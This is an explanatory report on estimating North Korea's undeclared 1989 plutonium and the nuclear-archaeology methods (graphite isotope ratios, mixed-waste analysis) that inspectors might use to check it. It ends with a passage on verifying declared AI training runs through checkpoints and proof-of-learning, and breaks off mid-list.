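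The American case also shows that access is not always enough. The US government can enter all of its own sites, but it cannot now make the measurements its plants failed to make in the 1940s and 1950s. North Korea's history should have been much easier to reconstruct, because in 1992 its reactor had been running for only six years, its reprocessing plant was a few years old, and most of the people who had operated them were presumably still there. North Korea may have refused access to hide plutonium, to protect a military base or to keep a bargaining chip, and the refusal alone did not show which.

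## How much plutonium was unaccounted for?

North Korea never let inspectors sample the suspected waste, so nobody could measure how much plutonium was missing. Outside experts worked out how much plutonium the 5 MWe reactor could have made by 1989, and how much of its fuel operators could have removed that year. Their worst-case estimates mostly fell between 6 and 13 kilograms, and the CIA later settled on 8 to 9. The true figure could be far lower, because the IAEA's samples indicated undeclared reprocessing but did not show how much.

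### Produced, discharged and separated

Published figures for North Korea's plutonium measure three different quantities. "Produced" plutonium is everything the reactor has made, including what is still in its core. "Discharged" plutonium is the part in fuel that operators have removed from the reactor. "Separated" plutonium is what the reprocessing plant has extracted from that fuel, and only separated plutonium can be used in a bomb.

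Albright's formula for annual plutonium production gives 6.6 kilograms at 25 megawatts and a capacity factor of 80 per cent. A later computer model of the reactor by de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt supports the formula. At constant full power, the model gives 8.1 kilograms a year and the formula gives 8.2. At a more realistic 22.5 megawatts and a capacity factor of 75 per cent, the model gives 5.6 kilograms and the formula gives 5.5.

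The formula's factor of 0.0009 kilograms per megawatt-day also gives the plutonium in a batch of discharged fuel:

discharged (kg) = M × B × 0.0009

separated (kg) = discharged × (1 − L)

Here M is the mass of the fuel in tonnes, B is its average burn-up in MWd/t, and L is the fraction of plutonium lost in reprocessing.

People often confuse the plutonium in discharged fuel with the plutonium separated from it. In 1994 Albright estimated that North Korea might have discharged fuel containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. Dreicer (2000) noted that this plutonium was in irradiated fuel and not yet separated. Even specialists can confuse the two. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) gives the same maximum of 10 kilograms for the plutonium discharged before 1990 and for the plutonium separated from it. Both figures could be right only if the plant had lost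 almost no plutonium during separation.

### How much fuel could operators have removed in 1989?

In December 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, said on television that North Korea had shut the reactor down for 100 days in 1989. An American official later told Albright that this figure was rough and that the shutdown had lasted closer to 70 days. North Korea acknowledged the shutdown but said that operators had removed only a few rods. American satellite images showed when the reactor was running, because a plume rose from its cooling tower, but they could not show what operators did with the fuel while it was off.

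Albright used the similar British reactors at Calder Hall to estimate how fast the operators could have replaced fuel. Each of those reactors had two unloading machines, and he calculated that one machine could remove about 120 rods a day. At that rate, one machine at Yongbyon would have needed about 65 days to unload the whole core. Loading fresh fuel with the same machine would have brought the total to between 100 and 130 days. In a 70-day shutdown, the operators could have replaced a half to two-thirds of the core with one machine, or all of it with two. Albright used a range of 25 to 50 tonnes for the fuel replaced.

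The 1994 unloading offers a rough check on these speeds. According to an IAEA official, North Korea removed most of the core between about 10 May and 15 June. Its two machines together removed a little over 200 rods a day, or just over 100 each, which is close to the British rate. But one of them was a new, faster model that Western intelligence had not known about, and another official said it had arrived only a few weeks before the work began. If so, operators probably had only the slower machine in 1989, which makes 25 tonnes more plausible than 50.

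However, the length of the shutdown may not have strictly limited how much fuel the operators could remove. Albright assumed that they had to stop the reactor to unload it, but Braun and colleagues later wrote that the operators could replace damaged rods while it was running.

A long shutdown is also weak evidence that operators removed a lot of fuel. Removing the 70 or 86 rods that North Korea admitted to would have taken less than a day at the British rate, so that alone does not explain the ten-week shutdown. But the reactor had run badly since it started, and repairs could easily have taken that long.

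### From tonnes of fuel to kilograms of plutonium

Albright assumed that all the discharged fuel had the burn-up implied by the IAEA's samples, 300 to 330 MWd/t. Such fuel contains 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. Using the midpoint of 0.285,

25 tonnes × 0.285 = 7.1 kg

50 tonnes × 0.285 = 14.3 kg

Albright then assumed that the plant had lost 10 per cent of the plutonium, which leaves about 6 to 13 kilograms of separated plutonium. North Korea had declared a loss of about 30 per cent, but he expected the operators to improve with practice. If they had not improved, the range would fall to between 5 and 10 kilograms.

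Albright also estimated that the plant's first line could have reprocessed a whole core from the 5 MWe reactor in three and a half to five months. He assumed that the designers had sized the line to serve both that reactor and the 50 MWe reactor under construction.

Only one of the main inputs to this estimate came from the IAEA's measurements:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
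| Length of the 1989 shutdown | 70–100 days | American officials |
| Unloading speed | About 120 rods a day per machine | Assumed from Calder Hall |
| Number of unloading machines in 1989 | One or two | Unknown |
| Plutonium-240 share | 2.25–2.5% | IAEA samples |
| Burn-up for that share | 300–330 MWd/t | US government reactor studies |
| Burn-up of the other discharged fuel | Same as the samples | Assumed |
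| Loss in reprocessing | 10% | Assumed |

Albright used North Korea's declaration of about 100 grams as the lower bound and called the discharge of 7 to 14 kilograms the most credible upper bound. The often-quoted range of 6 to 13 kilograms is therefore a range of worst cases, not his estimate of the likely amount. The top of that range is more than a hundred times the declared amount, and the calculation gives no reason to think any value between the two is more likely than another.

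### Why the upper estimate fell

The 14-kilogram figure assumes that the whole core had the same burn-up as the IAEA's samples. To reach that burn-up, the reactor would have had to run at about 55 per cent of its full output from 1986 through 1989. An American official told Albright that the reactor had run poorly for its first year and a half and gradually approached its intended power.

The samples probably came from fuel with above-average burn-up. Operators who unload only part of a core usually take the most irradiated fuel first, because it contains the most plutonium per tonne. According to an American official, if North Korea had removed half the core at the burn-up of the samples, the whole core would have averaged only about 200 MWd/t. North Korea told the IAEA, without supporting records, that the pattern of control rods had lowered the neutron flux on one side of the reactor,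 which would have increased the differences in burn-up between fuel rods.

Later work uses an even lower average for 1989, the 185 MWd/t that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt took from ISIS's 2000 book. For a full core, the formula gives

50 × 185 × 0.0009 = 8.3 kg

After a 10 per cent loss, about 7.5 kilograms would remain. On these assumptions, the worst case is about 40 per cent lower than Albright's 1994 figure, even if North Korea removed every rod.

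| Scenario | Fuel (tonnes) | Burn-up (MWd/t) | Plutonium discharged | Plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | 0.45 | 315 | 0.13 kg | 0.09 kg |
| Half the core, 1994 estimate | 25 | 315 | 7.1 kg | 6.4 kg |
| Full core, 1994 estimate | 50 | 315 | 14.2 kg | 12.8 kg |
| Full core, American official's average | 50 | 200 | 9.0 kg | 8.1 kg |
| Full core, later estimate | 50 | 185 | 8.3 kg | 7.5 kg |

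With the lower averages, the most irradiated half of the core would have held about 7 kilograms, and removing the other half would have added only one or two more. The length of the shutdown and the number of machines therefore matter less than they first seem to. The estimate depends most on whether North Korea removed a large part of the core at all, and neither the burn-up nor the unloading speed can establish that.

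The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* (2003) reports that South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts had suggested a much higher figure, as much as 24 kilograms. To make that much by 1989, the reactor would have had to run at about 30 megawatts for 80 per cent of the time, despite its early problems. The fuel would have had a burn-up of more than 500 MWd/t, and its plutonium would have been nearly 4 per cent plutonium-240. The IAEA found no more than about 2.5 per cent. North Korea could have reached 24 kilograms in other ways, such as by unloading the reactor more than once, but there is no public evidence that it did.

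The IRT research reactor might have added a little more plutonium. According to Albright and Brannan, some American agencies believed North Korea had separated another 1 to 2 kilograms from IRT fuel. Other agencies thought the IRT had produced no more than a few hundred grams, and the IAEA independently reached the same conclusion. A few hundred grams is still more than the few tens of grams that IAEA inspectors considered in 1992. The 1992 figure may have been lower because it covered only the extra plutonium North Korea might have separated, not everything the IRT had produced.

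### The CIA's "one or two" weapons

In November 1993 American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint classified assessment for the president and senior officials. Newspapers had reported its main conclusions by the end of December. Froscher (2019), a retired CIA analyst, writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the agencies reportedly saw a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already produced one or two nuclear weapons.

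Deseret News' *Dilemma Deepens over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (1993) reported that the agencies based this judgement on an estimate that North Korea could have extracted as much as 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two bombs "under optimum conditions". That is close to the top of Albright's 1994 range, so the agencies may also have assumed a full core with the burn-up of the IAEA's samples.

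The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department supported the conclusion. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed, arguing that the data were unpersuasive. Some senior policymakers also objected that the estimate was a worst case, based on how much plutonium North Korea could have made. The Independent's *N Korea has nuclear bombs, CIA alleges* called the evidence largely circumstantial, since no satellite picture, intercepted message or agent's report confirmed that a bomb existed. Three officials who had worked on North Korea policy later described the estimate as "precision without accuracy", according to Froscher.

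The State Department seems to have objected more to the claim about bombs than to the possible quantity of plutonium. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, by 2003 the department believed that North Korea had obtained about 6 to 8 kilograms, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 8 to 9.

It is also unclear what the "better than even" odds referred to. The newspapers and Froscher apply them to the existence of a weapon. But Albright and Brannan report that CIA officials who had worked on the assessments told ISIS there was a better than even chance that North Korea had *separated* the 8 to 9 kilograms. The two claims differ because North Korea could have had the plutonium without being able to build a bomb. As an invented example, suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that it had separated enough plutonium, and a 70 per cent chance that it could then have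 built a weapon. The chance that it had a weapon would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, which is less than even.

The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* notes that until mid-2001, unclassified American assessments said only that North Korea had produced enough plutonium for one or possibly two weapons. In December 2001 the intelligence agencies stated that they had judged in the mid-1990s that North Korea had produced the weapons themselves. By November 2002 the CIA was telling the public, without giving odds, that the North "has one or possibly two weapons". Inspectors had gained no new access to the pre-1992 evidence in those years, so the plutonium estimate had probably not become firmer. The agencies may have had secret information about North Korea's weapon designers.

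They also had reasons to prefer a high estimate. Albright said in 1994 that nobody wanted to underestimate North Korea's plutonium or mistake a weapons programme for a civilian one. The Independent made a similar point about the CIA, which critics had accused of underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War. According to Froscher's history, a CIA paper in May 1988 found no evidence that North Korea was pursuing a weapon, but by December 1991 American assessments treated a weapons programme as a fact. The declassified documents do not explain the change. None of this makes the 1993 estimate wrong, but a worst-case estimate of what North Korea could have done should not count as evidence that it did so.

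### How many bombs could 8 or 9 kilograms make?

The number of bombs depends on how much plutonium each one contains and how much the manufacturer loses while shaping the metal. Albright and Brannan assume 4 to 5 kilograms per weapon. They consider a loss of 20 per cent reasonable for a first attempt, and the Energy Department's intelligence assessments used the same figure. At that rate, 8 to 9 kilograms would leave 6.4 to 7.2 kilograms of finished parts, enough for one weapon but not two.

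North Korea could have made two weapons only under favorable assumptions. Suppose it had 9 kilograms of plutonium and each weapon contained 4. Making the first weapon would take 5 kilograms, of which 1 would end up as scrap. If workers recovered all of that scrap and added it to the remaining 4 kilograms, they would again have 5, just enough for a second weapon. With a smaller stock, a weapon containing more plutonium or incomplete recovery, they would fall short. The Institute for Science and International Security had similarly concluded a year earlier, in *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* (2005), that North Korea was unlikely to have had enough plutonium for more than one weapon.

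A more skilled designer would need less plutonium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggested that designers of medium ability could build a small weapon with about 2 kilograms, so 8 to 9 kilograms might be enough for four or five. It also quoted William Perry, Aspin's successor as defence secretary, as saying in 1994 that North Korea could make five bombs from its plutonium if it had "very advanced technology". But the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki used 6.1 kilograms, and a country making its first weapon would probably want some margin for error. "One or two" bombs was therefore a reasonable estimate from 8 to 9 kilograms, which was itself a worst-case figure.

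### Could the 1994 fuel have settled the question?

If North Korea had replaced the core in 1989, the fuel it removed in 1994 would have spent about five years in the reactor instead of eight. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on North Korean nuclear issues at the US Department of Energy, suggested testing this by measuring the rods' burn-up when he spoke at the same 2000 event as Albright. If the measurements supported North Korea's account, he said, there would be less reason to worry about one or two early bombs.

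The average burn-up alone, however, would probably not have shown whether the core was loaded in 1986 or 1989. Albright's middle estimate for the 1994 core was 600 MWd/t. The reactor could have reached that by running at about 40 per cent of its full output since 1986, or at about 65 per cent since 1989. Both are believable, because the reactor had started badly and later improved. A result near 800 MWd/t would have been more useful, because a core loaded in 1989 could have reached that level only if the reactor had run at about 85 per cent for five years, which Albright considered "probably not credible".

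From 2003 North Korea reprocessed most or all of these rods, according to Albright and Brannan, so inspectors can no longer measure them.

### What is the missing plutonium worth today?

North Korea has since made several times as much plutonium as it could have hidden in 1989. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculated its stock in 2020 under two assumptions. If operators removed no significant amount of fuel before 1994, the reactor had produced about 77 kilograms in total. The two researchers subtracted 10 per cent for reprocessing losses, another 10 per cent for losses in making metal, and 22 kilograms for the four nuclear tests that they assumed had used plutonium:

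77.0 − 7.7 − 6.9 − 22 = 40.4 kg

If North Korea had also unloaded and reprocessed a full core in 1989, the stock would be 45.7 kilograms, which is 5.3 kilograms more than if it had not, or enough for about one bomb. The difference is smaller than the 8.3 kilograms in the 1989 core, partly because of the losses and partly because a core loaded in 1989 would have built up less plutonium by 1994 than one loaded in 1986.

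The uncertainties are larger than this difference. The study gives a margin of 8.0 kilograms for the lower estimate and 9.5 for the higher one, so their ranges of about 32 to 48 kilograms and about 36 to 55 overlap. Most of that uncertainty comes from how the reactor ran in later years. Even an exact figure for North Korea's plutonium in 2020 might not be enough to determine whether it had unloaded the reactor in 1989.

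More recent estimates are close to these figures. In a 2021 interview published by 38 North, *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Stockpiles*, Siegfried Hecker gave a range of 25 to 48 kilograms. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page gives about 40 kilograms for 2024. The 2026 yearbook from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists 0.04 tonnes (40 kilograms) at the beginning of 2025. That figure is rounded to the nearest 10 kilograms, so adding the plutonium from 1989 might not change it.

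NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives a much higher range, 66 to 81 kilograms. This range includes the 77 kilograms that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate the reactor had produced in total, before subtracting losses and the plutonium used in nuclear tests. NTI's figure may therefore be for all the plutonium produced, while the other sources' figures are for what is left.

North Korea's later declaration does not resolve the question either. According to SIPRI, it reportedly declared a stock of 37 kilograms in June 2008, after reprocessing the fuel it unloaded in 1994 and 2005. On de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's figures, that fuel would have yielded about 36 kilograms after a 10 per cent loss, which fits the declaration without any hidden plutonium from 1989. But if the 37 kilograms left out the plutonium used in the 2006 test, perhaps 6 kilograms, the total would have been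 about 43, which an early discharge would make easier to explain. A government that wanted to hide the plutonium from 1989 would presumably have left it out of the declaration anyway.

The missing plutonium matters even less to the size of the arsenal, because North Korea now also enriches uranium for weapons. In 2021 Hecker thought it most likely had enough material for about 45 bombs. At his figure of 5 kilograms per bomb, plutonium could have supplied only 5 to 10 of them. Albright estimates that North Korea had 38 to 68 weapons at the end of 2023. He also expects that a newer reactor at Yongbyon, once fully operational, will be able to make about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than twice what the CIA thought North Korea had hidden. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister put the arsenal at 80 to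 120 warheads in August 2026, a day after President Trump had said 57. Those two official figures differ by at least 23 warheads, while American agencies in 1993 were arguing about one or two bombs.

The 1989 plutonium would matter much more if North Korea ever agreed to give up its weapons. Inspectors would then have to check a declaration of its entire stock, and a missing 5 kilograms could be a bomb the country had kept. They could not detect that shortfall by comparing the declared total with an estimate of 40 kilograms, because the estimate might be wrong by 8 kilograms.

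## Could today's methods settle what happened?

If inspectors returned to Yongbyon, they could try two methods the IAEA did not have in 1992. One uses trace elements in the reactor's graphite to estimate how many neutrons have passed through it since 1986. The other uses the isotopes in mixed reprocessing waste to identify the batches of fuel the waste came from. In computer simulations, the waste method could show whether North Korea had emptied the whole reactor in 1989. But it would probably miss a discharge that yielded only a kilogram or so of plutonium, and nobody has tried it on real waste from several cores.

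Both methods belong to nuclear archaeology, which uses physical traces and records to reconstruct past production of nuclear material. The physicist Steve Fetter set out the idea in 1993 in *Nuclear Archaeology*, which proposed one technique for reactors and another for uranium enrichment plants.

Repeating the IAEA's original tests would be less useful now. In July 1992 the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 should have been about 50 per cent higher in plutonium separated in 1989 than in plutonium separated in 1990. That gap falls to about 6 per cent by the end of 2026, because most of the plutonium-241 in both has decayed. A good laboratory could still measure the difference, but North Korea has since put tens of kilograms of newer plutonium through the same plant, so inspectors would first have to find particles of the old plutonium among the new.

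### Counting neutrons in the graphite

Operators replace the 5 MWe reactor's fuel, but the graphite around it normally stays in place for the reactor's whole life. Reactor graphite contains tiny impurities, including one or two tenths of a part per million of boron. Natural boron is about 20 per cent boron-10 and 80 per cent boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly absorbs any, so the share of boron-10 falls as the reactor runs:

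B-11 / B-10 = 4.0 × e^(σF)

Here F is again the fluence, in neutrons per square centimetre, and σ is the chance, per unit of fluence, that a boron-10 atom absorbs a neutron. Inspectors do not need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because the natural ratio of the two isotopes is about 4.0 everywhere.

*Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang, 2011) describes a four-step procedure. Inspectors first choose a suitable element. They then drill samples about 1 centimetre wide and 2 centimetres long from many places in the graphite and measure the element's isotope ratio in each. Next, a reactor model is used to convert each ratio into the amount of plutonium made in the neighbouring fuel. Finally, analysts fit a smooth three-dimensional curve through the local results and add up the plutonium for the whole core.

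The method needs many samples because the neutrons are much denser at the centre of the core than at the edges. In one channel of a simulated reactor, Kang found about 5 atoms of boron-10 for every 100 of boron-11 at the bottom, but only 0.3 in the middle. With 200 simulated samples from a quarter of the core, the method estimated a total of 42.8 kilograms of plutonium, about 1 per cent more than the 42.4 kilograms in the simulation that generated the samples.

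Scientists have also used the method on real reactors. Kang reports that it gave accurate results when the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested it on the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. In 1994 Britain let American scientists measure samples from Trawsfynydd, a Welsh power station with reactors of the same general type as the one at Yongbyon.

### Which isotopes to measure

Some isotope ratios give much better estimates than others. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt compare them using a sensitivity factor, S:

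S = |dR/dF| × F / R

R is the isotope ratio, and S is the percentage by which it changes when the fluence rises by 1 per cent. A high value is better, because

percentage error in fluence = percentage error in ratio / S

For boron, the exponential formula above makes S equal to σF, which is the natural logarithm of R/4.0. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate that the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 would have reached 44.9 by 2018, so S is about 2.4. A 1 per cent error in measuring the ratio would therefore change the fluence by only 0.4 per cent, which corresponds to about 0.3 kilograms of the 77 kilograms of plutonium they estimate the reactor had produced. Their simulation gives 0.6 kilograms, still far too little for a bomb. The ratio of samarium-147 to samarium-148 changes much more slowly, and a 1 per cent error there would change the plutonium estimate by 5.6 kilograms.

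Some ratios stop changing. After about a fifth of the reactor's exposure up to 2018, neutrons would have been destroying samarium-149 as fast as they created it. From then on, the ratio of samarium-148 to samarium-149 is almost useless for estimating fluence. The ratio would be useful if North Korea had replaced the graphite shortly before a recent campaign, because the new blocks would have had little exposure. The boron estimate assumes that North Korea never replaced the graphite. Doing so would have been a large job, since Kang lists 300 tonnes of it in the moderator alone.

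### Why the graphite cannot date a discharge

Even a perfect measurement of the graphite would not show when North Korea unloaded the reactor. A boron-10 atom destroyed in 1988 leaves the same trace as one destroyed in 2017, so a sample shows only the graphite's total exposure to neutrons over all the years. That total could be the same whether the first core stayed in place until 1994 or operators replaced it in 1989.

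Inspectors could try to isolate the early years by subtracting what the reactor did later. But de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's estimates for the four cores irradiated between 2003 and 2018 total about 50 kilograms of plutonium, and could be wrong by about 8 kilograms. That possible error is as much plutonium as the whole core would have contained in 1989.

The number of times operators changed the fuel also affects how much plutonium a given exposure produces, because the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium the neutrons destroy. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's figures imply about 0.91 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day for fuel with a burn-up of 280 MWd/t, and 0.85 grams at 650 MWd/t. Kang's simulation gives 0.77 grams at 1,100 MWd/t.

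Kang reached 1,100 MWd/t by treating the fuel as if it had stayed in the reactor from the 1980s until 2007, although North Korea had emptied the core in 1994 and 2005. Dividing roughly the same exposure among three cores gives about 47 kilograms of plutonium instead of 42. The graphite would look much the same in both cases, but the difference is about enough plutonium for one bomb. By the same reasoning, replacing the first core in 1989, at 185 MWd/t, would have added about 1.5 kilograms with little effect on the graphite.

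Kang concluded that inspectors could get an accurate plutonium total without the reactor's operating history, but tested only one history. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, varied the history and got a less encouraging result. They started from one hypothetical boron measurement and ran a model of the Yongbyon reactor many times with different burn-ups, power levels and nuclear data. If inspectors knew that the average burn-up of each core was between 300 and 500 MWd/t, the measurement implied 57 to 62 kilograms of plutonium. If they knew only that it was between 200 and 1,300 MWd/t, the range widened to 51 to 62 kilograms. At 4 kilograms per weapon, the uncertainty is about one weapon in the first case and three in the second.

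The graphite could still expose a declaration that greatly understated the reactor's total output. But inspectors can't interpret it precisely without knowing how often North Korea changed the fuel, and the refueling in 1989 is the point in dispute.

### Working backwards from mixed waste

Reprocessing waste contains isotopes from each batch of fuel, so it could show how many cores North Korea had reprocessed. Jung and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study, using simulated waste and two possible reactor histories. In one, the first core stayed in the reactor until 1994, and in the other, operators replaced all of it in 1989.

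| Years in reactor | Burn-up without a 1989 discharge (MWd/t) | Burn-up with a 1989 discharge (MWd/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | – | 185 |
| 1989–1994 | – | 500–700 |
| 1986–1994 | 600–700 | – |
| 2003–2005 | 230–330 | 230–330 |
| 2005–2007 | 220–310 | 220–310 |
| 2013–2015 | 220–310 | 220–310 |
| 2016–2018 | 230–320 | 230–320 |

The first step was to create the waste. For each core, the researchers calculated which isotopes the fuel would contain and how they would decay after it left the reactor. They then added the cores together as if all the waste had gone into one tank, which made a mixture of five batches in the first history and six in the second. For any two isotopes j and k, the ratio in the tank is

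ratio = (total of isotope j from all cores) / (total of isotope k from all cores)

Every core counts equally because each contained the same amount of fuel.

An algorithm then looked for the isotope ratios that depended most on burn-up and on cooling time, the time since the fuel left the reactor. It selected eight, involving isotopes of barium, cadmium, europium, gadolinium and samarium, whereas the IAEA had compared plutonium isotopes in 1992. The researchers assumed a 5 per cent uncertainty in each ratio to cover errors in both the measurements and the reactor model.

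They then worked backwards, using Bayes' rule:

probability of a history, given the waste ∝ probability of the waste, given that history × prior probability of the history

The prior probability is what inspectors believe before they measure anything, perhaps based on satellite pictures or the state's declaration. Jung and colleagues set a range for the burn-up and cooling time of each batch and treated every value in the range as equally likely. A computer tried many combinations, calculated the eight ratios for each, and favoured those whose ratios came closest to the simulated measurements. Running a full reactor simulation for every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers used a faster statistical model trained on such simulations.

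Each batch has two unknowns, its burn-up and its cooling time, so five batches have ten and six have twelve. Eight ratios are not enough to determine that many, so the result depends partly on the priors.

### Three sets of assumptions

Jung and colleagues first tried to recover the burn-ups and cooling times in the five-batch history. They ran the analysis with three sets of priors.

When the researchers started with ranges based on public estimates of how the reactor had run, the waste was consistent with those estimates but added little information. The estimate for the 1986–1994 core became somewhat more precise, but most of the other results were spread almost evenly across the starting ranges.

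When the ranges were much wider, the estimated burn-ups of all five batches peaked at the true values. So the ratios did contain information about each batch, but the public estimates were already about as precise as the method could be.

In the third test, the researchers set the burn-up ranges too high, so that the true values lay below them. The results clustered at the bottom of each range, as close to the true values as they could get. An inspector would know from this that the assumed burn-ups were wrong and in which direction. A state hiding plutonium would be more likely to declare burn-ups that were too low. The study did not test this case, but the results should then cluster at the top of each range.

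The method could not recover the cooling times with any of the three sets of priors. It might show that the tank held waste from six cores, but the 1989 date would have to come from other evidence, such as the satellite images of the shutdown.

### Five batches or six?

To test whether the waste could reveal a 1989 discharge, the researchers analysed each simulated tank twice, once assuming five batches and once assuming six. They compared the two models with leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict a measurement left out of the fitting. The model with the correct number of batches scored higher in both cases.

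They also used the scores to estimate the reactor's total plutonium production. Before the waste analysis, they gave the two histories equal weight and estimated 81±3 kilograms. The analysis lowered the estimate to 79±2 if there had been no discharge in 1989, and raised it to 83±3 if there had been one. Both changes were in the right direction, but they were small and the two final ranges overlap. The choice between five and six batches is therefore better evidence about 1989 than the total is.

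But two correct answers are too few to show how often the method would be wrong. The two histories also differ in total burn-up, not just in the number of discharges. At the midpoint of each range, total burn-up was 650 MWd/t by 1994 in the first history and 785 MWd/t across two cores in the second. The method may partly have detected this difference of about a fifth. A stricter test would give both histories the same total burn-up.

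Real waste would also be messier than the waste in the study, which assumed that North Korea had reprocessed every core completely and mixed all the waste evenly in one tank. Waste tanks at some American sites contain sludge and solids in hard-to-reach places, which makes it difficult to get a representative sample.

Newer work has begun to use real measurements. In an abstract in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), from a meeting of the German Physical Society (DPG), Jung reports correctly reconstructing the operation of two real reactors from a database of used-fuel measurements. One was a Magnox-type reactor, the family that includes the 5 MWe reactor. Jung calls these first steps, and recovering the history of used fuel is easier than separating five or six batches in a tank. An earlier DPG abstract describes neural networks that can suggest several possible burn-ups for different batches and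 that need fewer isotope ratios, which would make the measurements cheaper.

### Would a small discharge be visible?

Jung and colleagues considered only a full discharge in 1989 or none. They write that researchers could adapt the method to partial discharges, but this would add at least one more unknown, the amount of fuel removed. If operators had replaced only part of the core then, the fuel they removed in 1994 would also have included both older and newer rods.

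A small discharge would be hard to find, as a rough calculation shows. Fission products build up in proportion to the heat that fuel produces, and in either history the reactor had produced about 90,000 megawatt-days of heat by 2018. The last column below gives each discharge's share of that total, which is roughly its share of the fission products in the tank.

| Fuel reprocessed from the first core | Fuel (tonnes) | Plutonium in the fuel | Share of fission products |
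|---|---|---|---|
| The rods North Korea declared | 0.45 | 0.13 kg | 0.2% |
| Extra rods at the samples' burn-up | 3.5 | 1 kg | 1% |
| More extra rods at the same burn-up | 17.5 | 5 kg | 6% |
| The whole core, at 185 MWd/t | 50 | 8.3 kg | 10% |

If each isotope ratio had an uncertainty of 5 per cent, a batch that supplied 1 per cent of the fission products would be almost undetectable unless its ratios were several times higher or lower than those of the other waste. A discharge containing 5 kilograms of plutonium would be on the borderline of detection. The method might therefore confirm or rule out the worst-case estimates for 1989, but it could not show that North Korea had separated only the 90 grams it declared.

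Jung and colleagues had similar results in an earlier study, in 2024, which simulated mixtures of two batches of waste from a pressurised water reactor. The method usually failed to recover the batches' histories when both had a low burn-up (1,500 to 3,000 MWd/t, which is still far above anything at Yongbyon). It usually succeeded when one had a high burn-up and the other a low one, although some tests failed when the low burn-up batch was a very small part of the mixture. The comparison is not exact, because that study used wider priors, assumed errors of 10 per cent and chose its isotope ratios for fuel with a higher burn-up.

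Inspectors would have a much better chance with waste that North Korea had never mixed. The 2024 study simulated single batches from a reactor modelled on the one at Yongbyon. The true burn-up fell within the method's estimated range in 197 of 200 tests, and the true age did in 195. The oldest simulated waste was about 27 years old, and waste from fuel discharged in 1989 would now be 37, so the tests did not cover waste that old. Even so, a tank with waste from a single early campaign could be more informative than a large tank with waste from every core. The suspected waste sites that North Korea closed to inspectors in 1992 and 1993 are the obvious places to look for such a tank.

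### One history that fits all the evidence

In *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, Göttsche proposes combining these methods because each has gaps. Inspectors would compare operating records, reactor samples, waste and measurements of the remaining plutonium, and look for a single history that fits them all. A state can falsify a logbook fairly easily, but would find it much harder to invent a history that also matches the reactor's graphite and the waste.

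Suppose North Korea did replace the whole core in 1989 and kept the waste from it out of the tank that inspectors sampled. The average burn-ups of the five cores whose waste was in the tank would add up to about 1,685 MWd/t. The graphite would have received neutrons from all six cores, whose burn-ups would add up to about 1,870 MWd/t. That 10 per cent difference could be large enough to detect if inspectors knew the burn-ups fairly well, and forged reactor logs would not remove it. But if North Korea had hidden only enough fuel for 1 kilogram of plutonium, the difference would be about 1 per cent, which is too small to detect given the uncertainties in both methods.

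Records can also make the waste analysis more precise. Göttsche describes a simulation in which a state declares one reprocessing campaign from 10 years ago but hides another from 30 years ago, and mixes the waste from both. The analysis used five isotopes to recover the burn-up, age and share of each batch. Adding correct information about the declared campaign reduced the uncertainty about the hidden one by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. The method could recover the ages probably because there were only two batches, 20 years apart, and both made up a large part of the mixture. A core discharged in 1989 would be harder to pick out among five others.

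North Korea's nuclear programme is also becoming harder to reconstruct. In October 2023 the country started up a second reactor that could make plutonium, the Experimental Light Water Reactor (studied in Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues, *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea*, 2025). Neutrons from the new reactor leave no trace in the older reactor's graphite. If North Korea reprocesses the new reactor's fuel, the waste could go into the same tanks and add more batches to the mixture.

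Göttsche expects researchers to need at least another decade to develop and test the full set of methods. Inspectors would also have to return to North Korea, because satellites cannot measure boron in the reactor's graphite or europium in a waste tank.

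## How could a declared AI training history be checked against the traces it leaves?

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model starts with random weights. The training program feeds it a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a fault. A training transcript is a declared record of the whole run: the data, the order in which the program used it, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.

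A verifier with a transcript of a training run is in a similar position to the IAEA when it had North Korea's account of its 1990 campaign. The verifier wants to know whether the run happened as described. Finding out whether the developer also carried out undeclared runs is a separate problem.

The verifier's job is easier than the IAEA's in one respect, because the verifier can repeat part of the training, while nobody could repeat the campaign at Yongbyon. But computer files don't age as plutonium does. A checkpoint saved last week can be identical to one saved last year, so the verifier needs some other way to date it.

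### Running part of the training again

Jia and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. Later versions follow roughly these steps:

1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training. Two neighbouring checkpoints mark the start and end of a segment. The developer also records the code, the settings and the order of the data for each segment.
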